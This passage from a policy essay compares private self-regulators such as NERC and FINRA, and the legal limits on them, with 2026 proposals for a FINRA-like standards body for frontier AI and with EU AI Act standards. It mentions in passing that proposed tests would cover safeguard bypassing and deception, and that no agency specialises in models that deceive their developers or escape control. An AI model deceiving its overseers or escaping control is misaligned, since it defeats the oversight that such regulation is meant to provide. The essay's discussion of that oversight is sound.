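The industry votes on NERC's drafts before they reach its board. Voters belong to ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and small customers. According to NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), a draft passes if at least 75 per cent of the voters registered for that ballot respond and the weighted vote in favour reaches two thirds. A segment has a weight of 1 if it casts ten or more votes, and 0.1 per vote if it casts fewer. Each segment's weight is divided between yes and no in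 proportion to its votes.

A real ballot shows what this does. NERC published these results for a revised standard on the physical security of grid sites:

| Segment | For | Against | Weight | Weighted vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 43 | 31 | 1.0 | 0.581 |
| Regional grid operators | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.500 |
| Utilities that supply customers | 36 | 23 | 1.0 | 0.610 |
| Utilities that rely on others' lines | 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.545 |
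| Generators | 29 | 26 | 1.0 | 0.527 |
| Brokers and marketers | 22 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.524 |
| Large customers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small customers | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Regulators and other public bodies | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Regional reliability bodies | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.400 |
| Total | 147 | 108 | 6.4 | 3.888 |

Dividing 3.888 by 6.4 gives 60.75 per cent, so the draft failed despite majority support in every segment that voted. NERC did not count two other votes against the draft because those voters had not explained their objections.

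Weighting stops the 74 transmission owners from outvoting everyone else, and it gives customers and public bodies up to three of the ten units of weight. But in this ballot customers and public bodies cast only two votes, which counted for 0.2 of the 6.4 units, about 3 per cent. If ten large customers and ten small ones had all voted yes, the draft would have passed with 5.788 of 8.3 units, or 69.7 per cent.

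### The standard that failed three times

Solar farms, wind farms and batteries feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that react to a disturbance within milliseconds. Some owners set them to cut output or disconnect when voltage or frequency jumps, which can make a small fault worse. FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) says the industry had known about the problem since at least 2016. In October 2023 FERC ordered NERC to submit standards by 4 November 2024 that would require these plants to "ride through" disturbances, meaning stay connected and keep working.

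The first ballot closed in April 2024 with 25.37 per cent in favour, according to the *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2024) kept by the New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC), which votes in these ballots. By August, NYSRC was recording 52.89 per cent, the third failure by FERC's count. That month, NERC's board used for the first time a power described in NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time* (2024). The power allowed the board to call a technical conference, have the draft revised and hold one more ballot, then consider adopting the standard with 60 per cent support instead of two thirds, all within 45 days.

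The October ballot did not need the lower threshold, passing with 84 per cent according to NYSRC. The prospect of losing their veto may have swayed some voters, but the text had also changed. NERC told FERC that it had considered ride-through requirements stricter than those in a voluntary standard from the engineers' institute IEEE, but had dropped them because of industry comments at the conference.

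NERC met FERC's deadline on the last day. FERC approved the standard almost nine months later, in July 2025, but gave NERC a year to clarify what evidence an owner needs to claim an exemption for old equipment. NERC also had to report later on how the exemptions affected the grid, and to consider two further concerns from industry, one of them about plants still under construction. NERC's revised version passed in July 2026 with 88.12 per cent, according to NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026), although NYSRC voted against it.

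FERC cannot write a standard, but it can approve one, send it back, or order NERC to produce one on a particular subject. In this case the order mattered more than the approval, because without it three failed ballots would have left the grid without a standard, and FERC would have had nothing to veto. FERC used the same power in July 2026, when it told NERC to address the risks that large computing loads create for the grid, according to the Troutman Energy Report.

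The order left open how strict the standard would be. FERC could limit the exemptions and require plants to ride through disturbances, but the industry's votes and comments still influenced the numbers in the standard. The 2005 law requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's expertise on technical content.

### The boards

FINRA has 22 governors: 10 from the industry, 11 from the public and the chief executive. According to FINRA, member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with seats divided by firm size, and the board appoints the rest, including the public governors, from its nominating committee's candidates. Public governors may have no material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory organization, but several spent their careers in finance, and two used to run the SEC division that approved the margin rule.

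That experience helps them understand the rules, and may also lead them to see a proposal as the industry and the SEC's staff do. In 2026 FINRA's board added Dan Gallagher, a former SEC commissioner who is now an executive at the broker Robinhood. FINRA announced the appointment after the board had approved the margin rule, which Robinhood supported in a letter to the SEC.

NERC's board consists of its chief executive and independent trustees, who may not have ties to the companies NERC regulates. A committee representing NERC's member sectors elects the trustees. The trustees act after the industry ballot and normally adopt or reject what the industry has agreed, so their independence matters most when the ballot fails. FERC also approves NERC's budget each year.

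### How closely the agencies look

Agencies influence private rules more than a count of outright rejections would show, because staff can ask for changes before a formal decision and a private body can withdraw a draft that seems likely to be rejected. In the spring of 2026, the SEC opened formal proceedings on two FINRA proposals within about a week, one on raising capital and the other on brokers' outside activities. FINRA amended the proposal on outside activities the same day the SEC opened proceedings on it.

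In 2007 FERC approved 83 of the first 107 standards NERC submitted and ordered changes to 56 of those 83. In 2012 it sent back a planning standard because its clause letting utilities plan to cut off some customers was too vague. FERC tends to approve a flawed standard and order a better version, since rejecting it could leave the grid with an older standard or none.

FERC's decisions can be slow. NERC submitted a revised cybersecurity standard in December 2024, and the approval appeared in the Federal Register (2026) fifteen months later. If the SEC misses its deadline for acting on a private rule, the rule becomes law. FERC has no such deadline, and a NERC standard does not take effect until FERC acts. This exposes the industry to longer delays, but it protects the public from rules that nobody in government has approved.

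NERC used its special procedure again for a cold-weather standard, according to RTO Insider's *Project 2024-03*. FERC approved the standard and ordered reports every two years until 2034 on whether it works.

In February 2026 the board also accepted a task force's plan to speed up the normal standard-setting procedure, and in May it asked for comments on the necessary rule changes (Mitchell 2026, *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*). Curry, in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?*, writes that about 24 people would replace the large ballot pools, and that some utilities fear losing their individual votes. A small body might help customers, who can more easily find two or three good representatives than twenty willing voters, but it would also be easier for the largest companies to lobby.

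A House subcommittee that oversees FINRA also examined its model in March 2026. In *HFSC Hearing*, SIFMA (2026), the brokers' trade association, defended the model as a valuable tool for protecting investors. It also asked for changes to FINRA's arbitration system, which settles nearly all disputes between customers and brokers. One change would let contracts limit or rule out punitive damages where the applicable law permits.

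### The private nondelegation doctrine

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the government must keep real control over private regulators, so American courts require it to supervise them. The Supreme Court's two leading cases on the doctrine both concern coal.

A 1935 law let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with unions representing most miners, agree on maximum working hours that would bind the remaining mines. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck it down, calling the arrangement "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people making the rule might have interests opposed to those of the people it bound. Congress replaced it in 1937 with a law under which boards of producers proposed minimum coal prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) the Court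 upheld the new scheme, because the producers worked under the commission, which set the prices.

The cases do not settle the many possible arrangements between a private majority that binds everybody and a public commission that can rewrite every proposal. Congress created one such arrangement in 2020, when it set up the private Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority to write national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law. It could reject a rule and recommend changes, but it could not make the changes itself.

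In 2022 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that the law gave the private authority the last word. The law's goals were so broad that almost any rule would be consistent with them, so the FTC could not object to the authority's policy choices. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to add to, delete and modify the rules. Appeals courts in other regions then upheld the amended law, and in 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the rule-writing part as well. It still objected to the enforcement part, because the authority could investigate people and bring cases against them without involving the FTC at the start.

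Enforcement was also the problem in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA wanted to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, through a fast procedure that would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the decision. Since a broker can hardly do business outside FINRA, Alpine might have closed before any public official reviewed its case. The federal appeals court in Washington held that this probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine and temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm without SEC review. The court did not hold that FINRA's rule-writing was unlawful, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

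The most recent guidance from the Supreme Court is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, among others. A private non-profit estimates each quarter how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the companies' contributions. The challengers called the FCC a rubber stamp because the estimates took effect if it did nothing for 14 days. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, reasoning that the FCC was in control because the non-profit's role was advisory and the FCC could change its figures. In a concurrence, Justice Jackson doubted that there should be a separate doctrine limiting delegation to private bodies.

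Three days later the Court set aside the appeals courts' decisions on horse racing and told them to reconsider in light of this ruling. Challengers of FINRA have turned to other arguments as well. In a July 2026 brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, the Washington Legal Foundation argued that FINRA wields executive power even though its officers were not appointed as the Constitution requires. If the courts accepted that argument, closer SEC review of FINRA's rules might not be enough to make FINRA constitutional.

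The cases so far require the private body to work under a public agency that can decide the substance of a rule before it binds anyone. A severe penalty such as expulsion may also need public review before it takes effect. An agency that approves every draft can satisfy the Constitution as long as it had the power to decide otherwise.

### The 2025 text of SB 813 compared

The March 2025 text of SB 813 gave California's Attorney General less control than any of these federal agencies has today:

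| Public official or agency | Can reject | Can change the text | Can order a new rule | What it reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, over FINRA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Each rule change |
| FERC, over NERC | Yes | No | Yes | Each standard |
| FTC, over horse racing, 2020 law | Yes | No | No | Each rule |
| FTC, after the 2022 amendment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Each rule |
| California Attorney General, over an MRO | Yes | No | No | A plan, every three years |

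The bill most closely resembles the horse-racing law that the Fifth Circuit rejected, but under that law the FTC saw every rule. The Attorney General would have seen only a plan for developing "measurable standards", then waited up to three years for the next application. If an MRO's test for biological weapons had proved weak, the Attorney General could have revoked the MRO's designation on the grounds in the bill but could not have ordered a better test. After the April 2025 hearing, the bill gained a power to set minimum requirements for every plan. This roughly matched FERC's power to order a standard, though it did not extend to the standard itself.

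This weakness does not prove that the bill was unconstitutional, because the federal doctrine mainly restrains Congress. California's courts apply their own rule, from *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), which requires the Legislature to settle the fundamental policy itself and provide an effective way to ensure that others carry it out. The bill never defined "acceptable mitigation of risk", so a court might have asked whether the Legislature had settled the fundamental policy on AI risk.

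Supporters could also have answered that no developer had to join, so the MROs would not have forced rules on developers as the coal producers had on others in *Carter Coal*. But the certificate would have defeated the claims of injured people who had not agreed to anything and whose interests were opposed to those of the companies paying for certification. The worry in *Carter Coal* was about people in that position.

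### When approval becomes a formality

Government approval answers the accountability objection better than it answers the other legitimacy objections. Voters do not choose the rules themselves, but someone harmed by a FINRA rule can identify the officials who allowed it, ask a member of Congress to question them, and in some cases challenge their decision in court. Officials can also reject a rule that a private board has adopted.

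Government approval does less to address capture, because the industry still writes the text that officials review. FERC learned that NERC had considered stricter requirements for solar and wind plants, but NERC submitted the version the industry would vote for. FERC can reject a proposed rule, but it needs its own expertise to identify better rules that were never submitted.

Courts sometimes notice when an agency has stopped checking the private rules it approves. In 2015 the SEC approved a plan from the Options Clearing Corporation, a self-regulatory organization that guarantees options trades, for the exchanges that own it to supply capital and receive dividends. Competing firms sued, and in *Susquehanna v. SEC* (2017) the federal appeals court in Washington found that the SEC had relied on the corporation's own analysis of whether the dividends were reasonable. The court sent the decision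 back, and the SEC rejected the plan in 2019. The firms that sued had money at stake and lawyers who understood the dividend calculations. Nobody in a similar position would sue over a lax AI safety test until somebody was hurt.

According to the Cato Institute, a loosely supervised private body exercises public power without enough accountability, while a tightly supervised one acquires the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. The SEC took three and a half months to review the margin rule, and FERC took almost nine to review the ride-through standard. An AI test can go out of date within weeks, so an agency that took this long to review each new version would often approve tests that were already outdated. The agency would be tempted to approve the organisation without reviewing its tests, as California has done.

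A compromise could draw on both of the SEC's procedures. An AI standards body could revise its tests immediately, subject to suspension within 60 days, but would need advance approval to change a pass mark. Under the hypothetical standard of 200 questions about biological weapons, the body could replace outdated questions immediately but would need approval to lower the mark from 190 refusals to 180. However, switching to questions that models refuse more readily would also loosen the standard. To catch that within 60 days, the agency would need staff who could run the old and new questions on the same models and compare the results.

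## The 2026 proposals for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI

In June 2026 the US government began restricting frontier models without a published standard. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

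Within weeks, AI executives and the Treasury were both promoting a private regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body whose rules for stockbrokers the SEC must approve. Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, had already argued for one in April in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). Thomas argued that competition pushes each developer to cut its safety work, and that rules binding all of them would remove that pressure. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety commitment, saying that keeping it alone made little sense while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

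Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, under one national system. But Amodei wanted a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models, while Google and Hassabis preferred the FINRA design.

### Hassabis's standards body

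In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a new Standards Body that would set the benchmark scores that make a model "frontier" and write the tests for frontier models. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, attempts to bypass safeguards and signs of deception, and would be updated perhaps every quarter. At first the body would develop them in consultation with the developers. Later it would hire enough experts to write its own "held-out" tests, which developers cannot see in advance and so cannot train their models to pass.

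Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the dangers became serious enough. Industry would provide most of the money, because the tests need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. Hassabis told Axios that independent members would hold a majority on the board. He had in mind winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and other credentialed experts, who would sit with representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He did not mention consumers or workers.

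Hassabis wants federal oversight but does not specify whether an agency would have to approve each test, or who would decide that the testing was good enough to become compulsory. That decision would make passing a private body's tests a condition of selling a model. Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that the plan needed a clear timetable for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules, and independent audits of whether companies had met them.

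The essay closes with questions about the values people want to live by, which Hassabis writes "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". He presents them as problems to address after the technical work. But deciding how many dangerous answers a model may give and still pass is partly a value judgment too, and under his plan the technical body would make it.

### The Treasury plan and a fuller design

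Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to the version in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), an independent regulator would report to the SEC, and both Wall Street firms and AI companies would play a larger role in setting safety standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal, and the President had not yet seen it. It was unclear what tests the regulator would use, who would fund it, or what the SEC would do.

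Wall Street has an unusual role in the plan. Banks buy AI systems and fear hackers who use them, so they have a reason to want strict testing for cyberattack risks, but much less reason to push for it on biological weapons.

Thomas supplied many of the missing details in a second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). The table compares the three designs. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department's AI testing unit.

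| | Hassabis | Treasury plan | Thomas, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tests | The body, at first in consultation with developers | Undecided, with a larger role for Wall Street and AI companies | The body's technical staff, including people on loan from developers |
| Who sits on the board | An independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Not reported | An independent majority, with industry members whom developers elect |
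| Who pays | Mostly AI companies | Undecided | Providers of computing power, through a levy |
| Who approves | Unspecified federal oversight | The SEC, in an undecided role | A new supervisor built from part of CAISI, which must approve every rule |

Company leaders liked the idea. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its supporters and reports that Altman and Elon Musk called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct federal regulation. The companies' reaction could mean that they expected a lenient regulator, or that they wanted rules they could plan around after watching the government block a rival's products without warning.

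### A regulator with very few members

FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, and no single broker can do much to change its rules. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, each with far more political influence than a typical broker. FINRA's $1.3 billion budget averages about $400,000 per firm, although large brokers pay much more than small ones. If six developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, the departure of one would remove a sixth of its budget. Congress could make membership compulsory, but Hassabis wants participation to be voluntary at first, when a developer could most easily leave.

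Thomas's proposed levy on computing power would spread the cost across everyone who uses AI. It would not entirely separate the payers from the regulated companies, because Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models.

Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, including former officials of the National Security Agency and NIST, argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that AI companies should not fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would fund shared testing equipment that every evaluator could use. This would rule out Hassabis's arrangement, in which industry funds the whole body.

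It would also be fairly cheap. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so a drafting staff of fifty would cost roughly $50 million a year, not counting computing. Neutral funding would be harder to find, because Congress can withhold an appropriation and some of the charitable donors who fund AI evaluation have invested in AI companies.

Independent board members are the other main defence against capture. Thomas would have them outnumber industry members by two or three and would require every independent candidate to win a majority of both groups, so that industry respects whoever is chosen. On a board with eight independent members and five from industry, three industry members could therefore reject any candidate they thought too strict. They could not appoint an ally by themselves, but if they kept rejecting replacements as independent members' terms ended,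 three vacancies would leave the board split five to five. The supervisor could veto candidates but not appoint them. A rule that members stay until they are replaced would help, though industry could then keep an independent member it liked by rejecting replacements.

Small numbers also have advantages. Thomas points out that SEC commissioners struggle to follow rule changes from many bodies, and that a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, whereas officials and journalists could watch a few AI developers closely. Rivals would watch one another too, since each finds different rules expensive and will often want the others held to a rule it can easily meet. Their monitoring would help enforce existing rules but would do less to get strict rules written, because all the developers save money if a costly test never reaches the rule book.

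FINRA's record also gives the critics some support. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, who thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers would rather pay them than pay for compliance. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG, a consulting firm, found at least 13 that qualified. It advises law firms that bring and defend securities cases, so it has an interest in the subject, but it worked from public records that anyone can check. An outsider trying to identify negligent AI developers would have no comparable public record of complaints and penalties.

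### Little law to apply

When the SEC reviews a FINRA rule, it can compare the rule with the Securities Exchange Act and decades of decisions about fraud and fair dealing. No federal statute limits how much a model may help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose Congress told an AI body only to reduce catastrophic risk, and the body submitted the test from earlier sections, in which a model passes by refusing 190 of 200 dangerous questions. A pass mark of 180 or 199 would fit that instruction equally well, so the supervising agency would have little legal ground to object to any of the three, and the private board would in effect decide how much danger the public must accept.

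Scientific consensus would not fill the gap either. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations warn that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate issued one day is no longer valid for a system that changes the next.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official now at the progressive think tank the Roosevelt Institute, draws a related conclusion from financial regulation in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026). Steele accepts that a self-regulatory body could do part of the work if it operates within a broader system of public regulation, but warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. In *Fear Itself* (2026), the institute's president, Elizabeth Wilkins, objects to industry self-regulation more broadly and wants workers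 and civil society to have a say.

Thomas's plan looks compatible with Steele's condition because it limits the body to catastrophic risks and leaves matters such as job losses and copyright to others. The politics are less compatible, since Thomas expects the plan to attract votes partly because companies want a federal law that overrides state AI rules and cannot get one without the support of safety advocates. If Congress struck that bargain and overrode laws such as California's SB 53 or the Illinois audit requirement, the private body would replace part of the public framework that Steele wants around it.

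The Council on Foreign Relations experts doubt that people would trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores privacy, jobs and inequality. They also expect allied governments to hesitate before accepting an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, thinks other countries might accept an independent body more readily than one the US government ran alone, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Both views could be right, since foreign governments may distrust both Washington and American companies.

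Some conservatives also object to private rule-making. *The Fifth Branch of Government Needs To Go* (2025), a Heritage Foundation commentary by a former senior fellow, argues that government should do the regulating itself and complains that FINRA's arbitrations are secret.

The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer defends the FINRA model to conservatives in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) with the slogan "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". The private body would develop tests and investigate failures, and a federal supervisor could approve, reject or rewrite its binding rules. Members would not control the threshold that decides who must join, whereas the Standards Body would control it under Hassabis's plan. Hoefer would let any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

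The expiry date answers part of the accountability objection, because elected lawmakers would have to take responsibility for the body again. But they would have little evidence to judge it by, because five years without a catastrophe would be likely whether its standards were strict or loose. If Congress failed to agree on a renewal, the rules would lapse, so a developer that disliked them could end them by lobbying for delay.

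### When the approving agency answers to the President

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court had upheld that protection in 1935, but in June 2026 it sided with the President in *Trump v. Slaughter*. As Thomas reads the decision, presidents can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so whichever agency supervises a self-regulatory body for AI will be under political control.

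If the private body raised the pass mark on the biological-weapons test from 190 refusals to 198 and a developer close to the President complained, the President could now tell SEC commissioners to reject the stricter mark and replace any who refused. Before the decision, commissioners could have approved it and expected to keep their jobs until their terms ended. The SEC would still have to give reasons that could survive in court, but it could easily write a rejection based on cost.

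This addresses the accountability objection by making someone clearly responsible. A voter who thinks the standard is too weak can blame one elected person, rather than a commission whose members serve staggered terms. But voters can only judge decisions they can see. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, which urged the President to release the confidential framework the government was already using to review frontier models.

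Presidential control makes capture easier because a company has to persuade only one person. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the President. The gift does not show that anyone bought a decision, and the administration later pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Presidential control can make a standard arbitrary, whether the result helps a company or hurts it.

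Political control also affects where the government keeps its expertise. Thomas thinks the SEC has unmatched experience supervising private regulators but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge a model's biological or cyber capabilities. CAISI has more of this technical expertise, but it is not a regulator. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its first choice because he had once worked for Anthropic.

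Thomas concludes that independence has to come from the private board. Only the board could remove its own members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and the statute would limit the subjects on which the supervisor could rewrite rules. Gadinis's accounting model relies on a similar separation. However, the clause that protects strict board members from dismissal by the President would also keep elected officials from dismissing lax ones. The supervisor's approval would remain the public's main control over the board, and the limits on rewriting rules would weaken it.

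### Constitutional objections

The law might not allow the private board that much independence. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026), Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, applies to AI the argument the foundation has made in court about how FINRA's officers are appointed. On this view, people who write and enforce federal rules must take office through a process Congress helps to control, such as Senate confirmation, and the President must be able to remove them. A board whose members could be removed only by each other would fail both requirements.

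No court has yet abolished FINRA on this ground. Hoefer's article reports that in April 2026 a federal district court rejected the broader challenge by Alpine Securities, the brokerage firm FINRA had tried to expel, after FINRA changed its expulsion rules. But FINRA grew out of an association of brokers, and a body Congress created from scratch might be easier to challenge. In 2002 Congress created a nonprofit board, the PCAOB, to oversee company auditors. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court treated the board's members as officers of the government and struck down part of their protection against dismissal.

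Thomas's April plan might reduce this risk by recognising an existing industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to which every major developer except Musk's xAI then belonged. The companies' own association would then write the rules, which is the arrangement critics of capture like least. Alternatively, Congress could have the SEC appoint the AI board. This would probably satisfy the Appointments Clause, but the board would lose the independence that the private form was supposed to provide, because after *Slaughter* the President would control the people who appointed its members and could probably have those members dismissed.

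The Cato Institute argues that Congress should avoid the problem by giving no private body that much power. It proposes several specialised evaluators, each attached to an agency with expertise in its subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The evaluators would write and run tests. A federal agency would make any decision to suspend a model or shut a developer out of the market, or review it before it took effect. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for all the evaluators.

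Splitting the work among agencies answers the complaint about inexpert supervisors better than the Treasury plan does. But it fits some dangers badly, because no existing agency specialises in models that deceive their developers or escape their control. Those dangers would presumably fall to CAISI. It also does not protect any evaluator from the President, who controls all the supervising agencies.

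Congress could instead give an ordinary agency the advantages of a private body, including market salaries, industry money and freedom from slow procedures. Thomas concedes this in principle but doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn $1 million. *Governing AI Without Agencies* adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal rules easier to challenge and enforcement harder, and predicts that much of US AI governance in the near term will therefore happen through structured self-regulation. These arguments about what is politically and legally practical do not show that a private author has a better right than an agency to decide how much danger is acceptable.

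### The accord of 29 September

The White House's next step was a voluntary one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which created no regulator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The President called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

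According to The Straits Times, "independent auditors" will assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended. This means developers set the standard their own systems are judged by. A model that answered ten of the 200 questions about biological weapons could satisfy the auditor if its designers had intended a pass mark of 190 refusals. The companies also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking into other systems "in unintended ways". Outsiders can check this more easily, because a break-in has a victim.

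The accord leaves open who may assess a developer and what counts as independence, as Desai objected in November. Desai also warns that a developer could limit what its auditor examines, and customers might then mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. A board committee would oversee the company's response to an auditor's findings, but the company's own directors would sit on it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects more broadly in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

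Its signatories disagreed about what came next. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. If it did so without changing them, the developers' own intentions would become the legal standard.

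Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but named no members. If he appointed and could dismiss them, voters would know whom to blame for its decisions, but the board would have none of the independence that Hassabis and Thomas want.

By early December, Congress had not created a self-regulatory body for AI, and its members were considering other models, such as the public regulator in Trahan's FRONTIER Act. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) urged Congress to create a new expert agency in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They compare Washington's habit of governing technology through laws written for other industries to the shortcuts programmers take under deadline, which make every later change harder. Putting AI safety under a securities regulator, as the Treasury plan would, looks like another such shortcut.

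Developers could set up a self-regulatory body without waiting for Congress. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, as wanting safety frameworks to develop "through democratic institutions". By September, OpenAI was reportedly planning a standards authority with Google and Anthropic. Thomas suggests that the President could speed up the creation of such a body under the Defense Production Act, which can exempt voluntary agreements between companies from antitrust rules, and could then make federal agencies buy only from developers that met the body's standards. Thomas also sees an incentive to join early, because the first participants would shape norms likely to survive once the law recognised the body. The electricity industry followed roughly that path when the organisation that had run its voluntary standards began writing the compulsory ones.

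## Privately drafted standards under the EU AI Act

The European Union had already asked two private bodies to write AI standards when American politicians were debating whether a private body should do so. The two bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, are associations of national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Their standards will set out how companies can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024.

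Most of the Act concerns "high-risk" systems, which organisations use in areas such as hiring, education, the courts and critical infrastructure. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage risks (Article 9), examine its data for bias (Article 10), allow for human oversight (Article 14) and make the software suitably accurate (Article 15). Article 9 also requires any remaining risk to be "acceptable", but it does not specify how much the software may favour men before the risk becomes unacceptable.

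Legislators deliberately left technical details out of the AI Act. Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements", and harmonised standards have supplied the specifics, such as how easily a toy may catch fire.

### From the Commission's request to the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard goes through six steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a request to the standards bodies under Article 10 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standards. It sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on AI in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and revised it in June 2025.
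2. JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up jointly in 2021, writes the drafts. Experts do this in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers. National delegations take the committee's strategic decisions.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through a national standards body.
4. The national standards bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
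5. The Commission assesses the standard against the Act and its own request.
6. If it is satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, Article 40 of the Act gives any company that follows the standard a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers.

The company with the ranking software may ignore the standard, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act. If it follows the standard, a regulator who thinks the software breaks the Act has to rebut the presumption that it complies. The Act lets the makers of most high-risk systems assess themselves without an outside verifier. Under Article 43, as adopted in 2024, makers of some biometric systems may also assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards, which are privately written, but must otherwise hire an approved outside body.

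The European Commission described its role in developing the standards in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but don't vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Their checklist covers whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce its tests. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but says it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content of one that fits the law.

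The Commission has used this power against a text that large companies wanted. According to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable because it covers risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. One committee member told the Observatory that the ISO definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. JTC 21 then wrote its own standard, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

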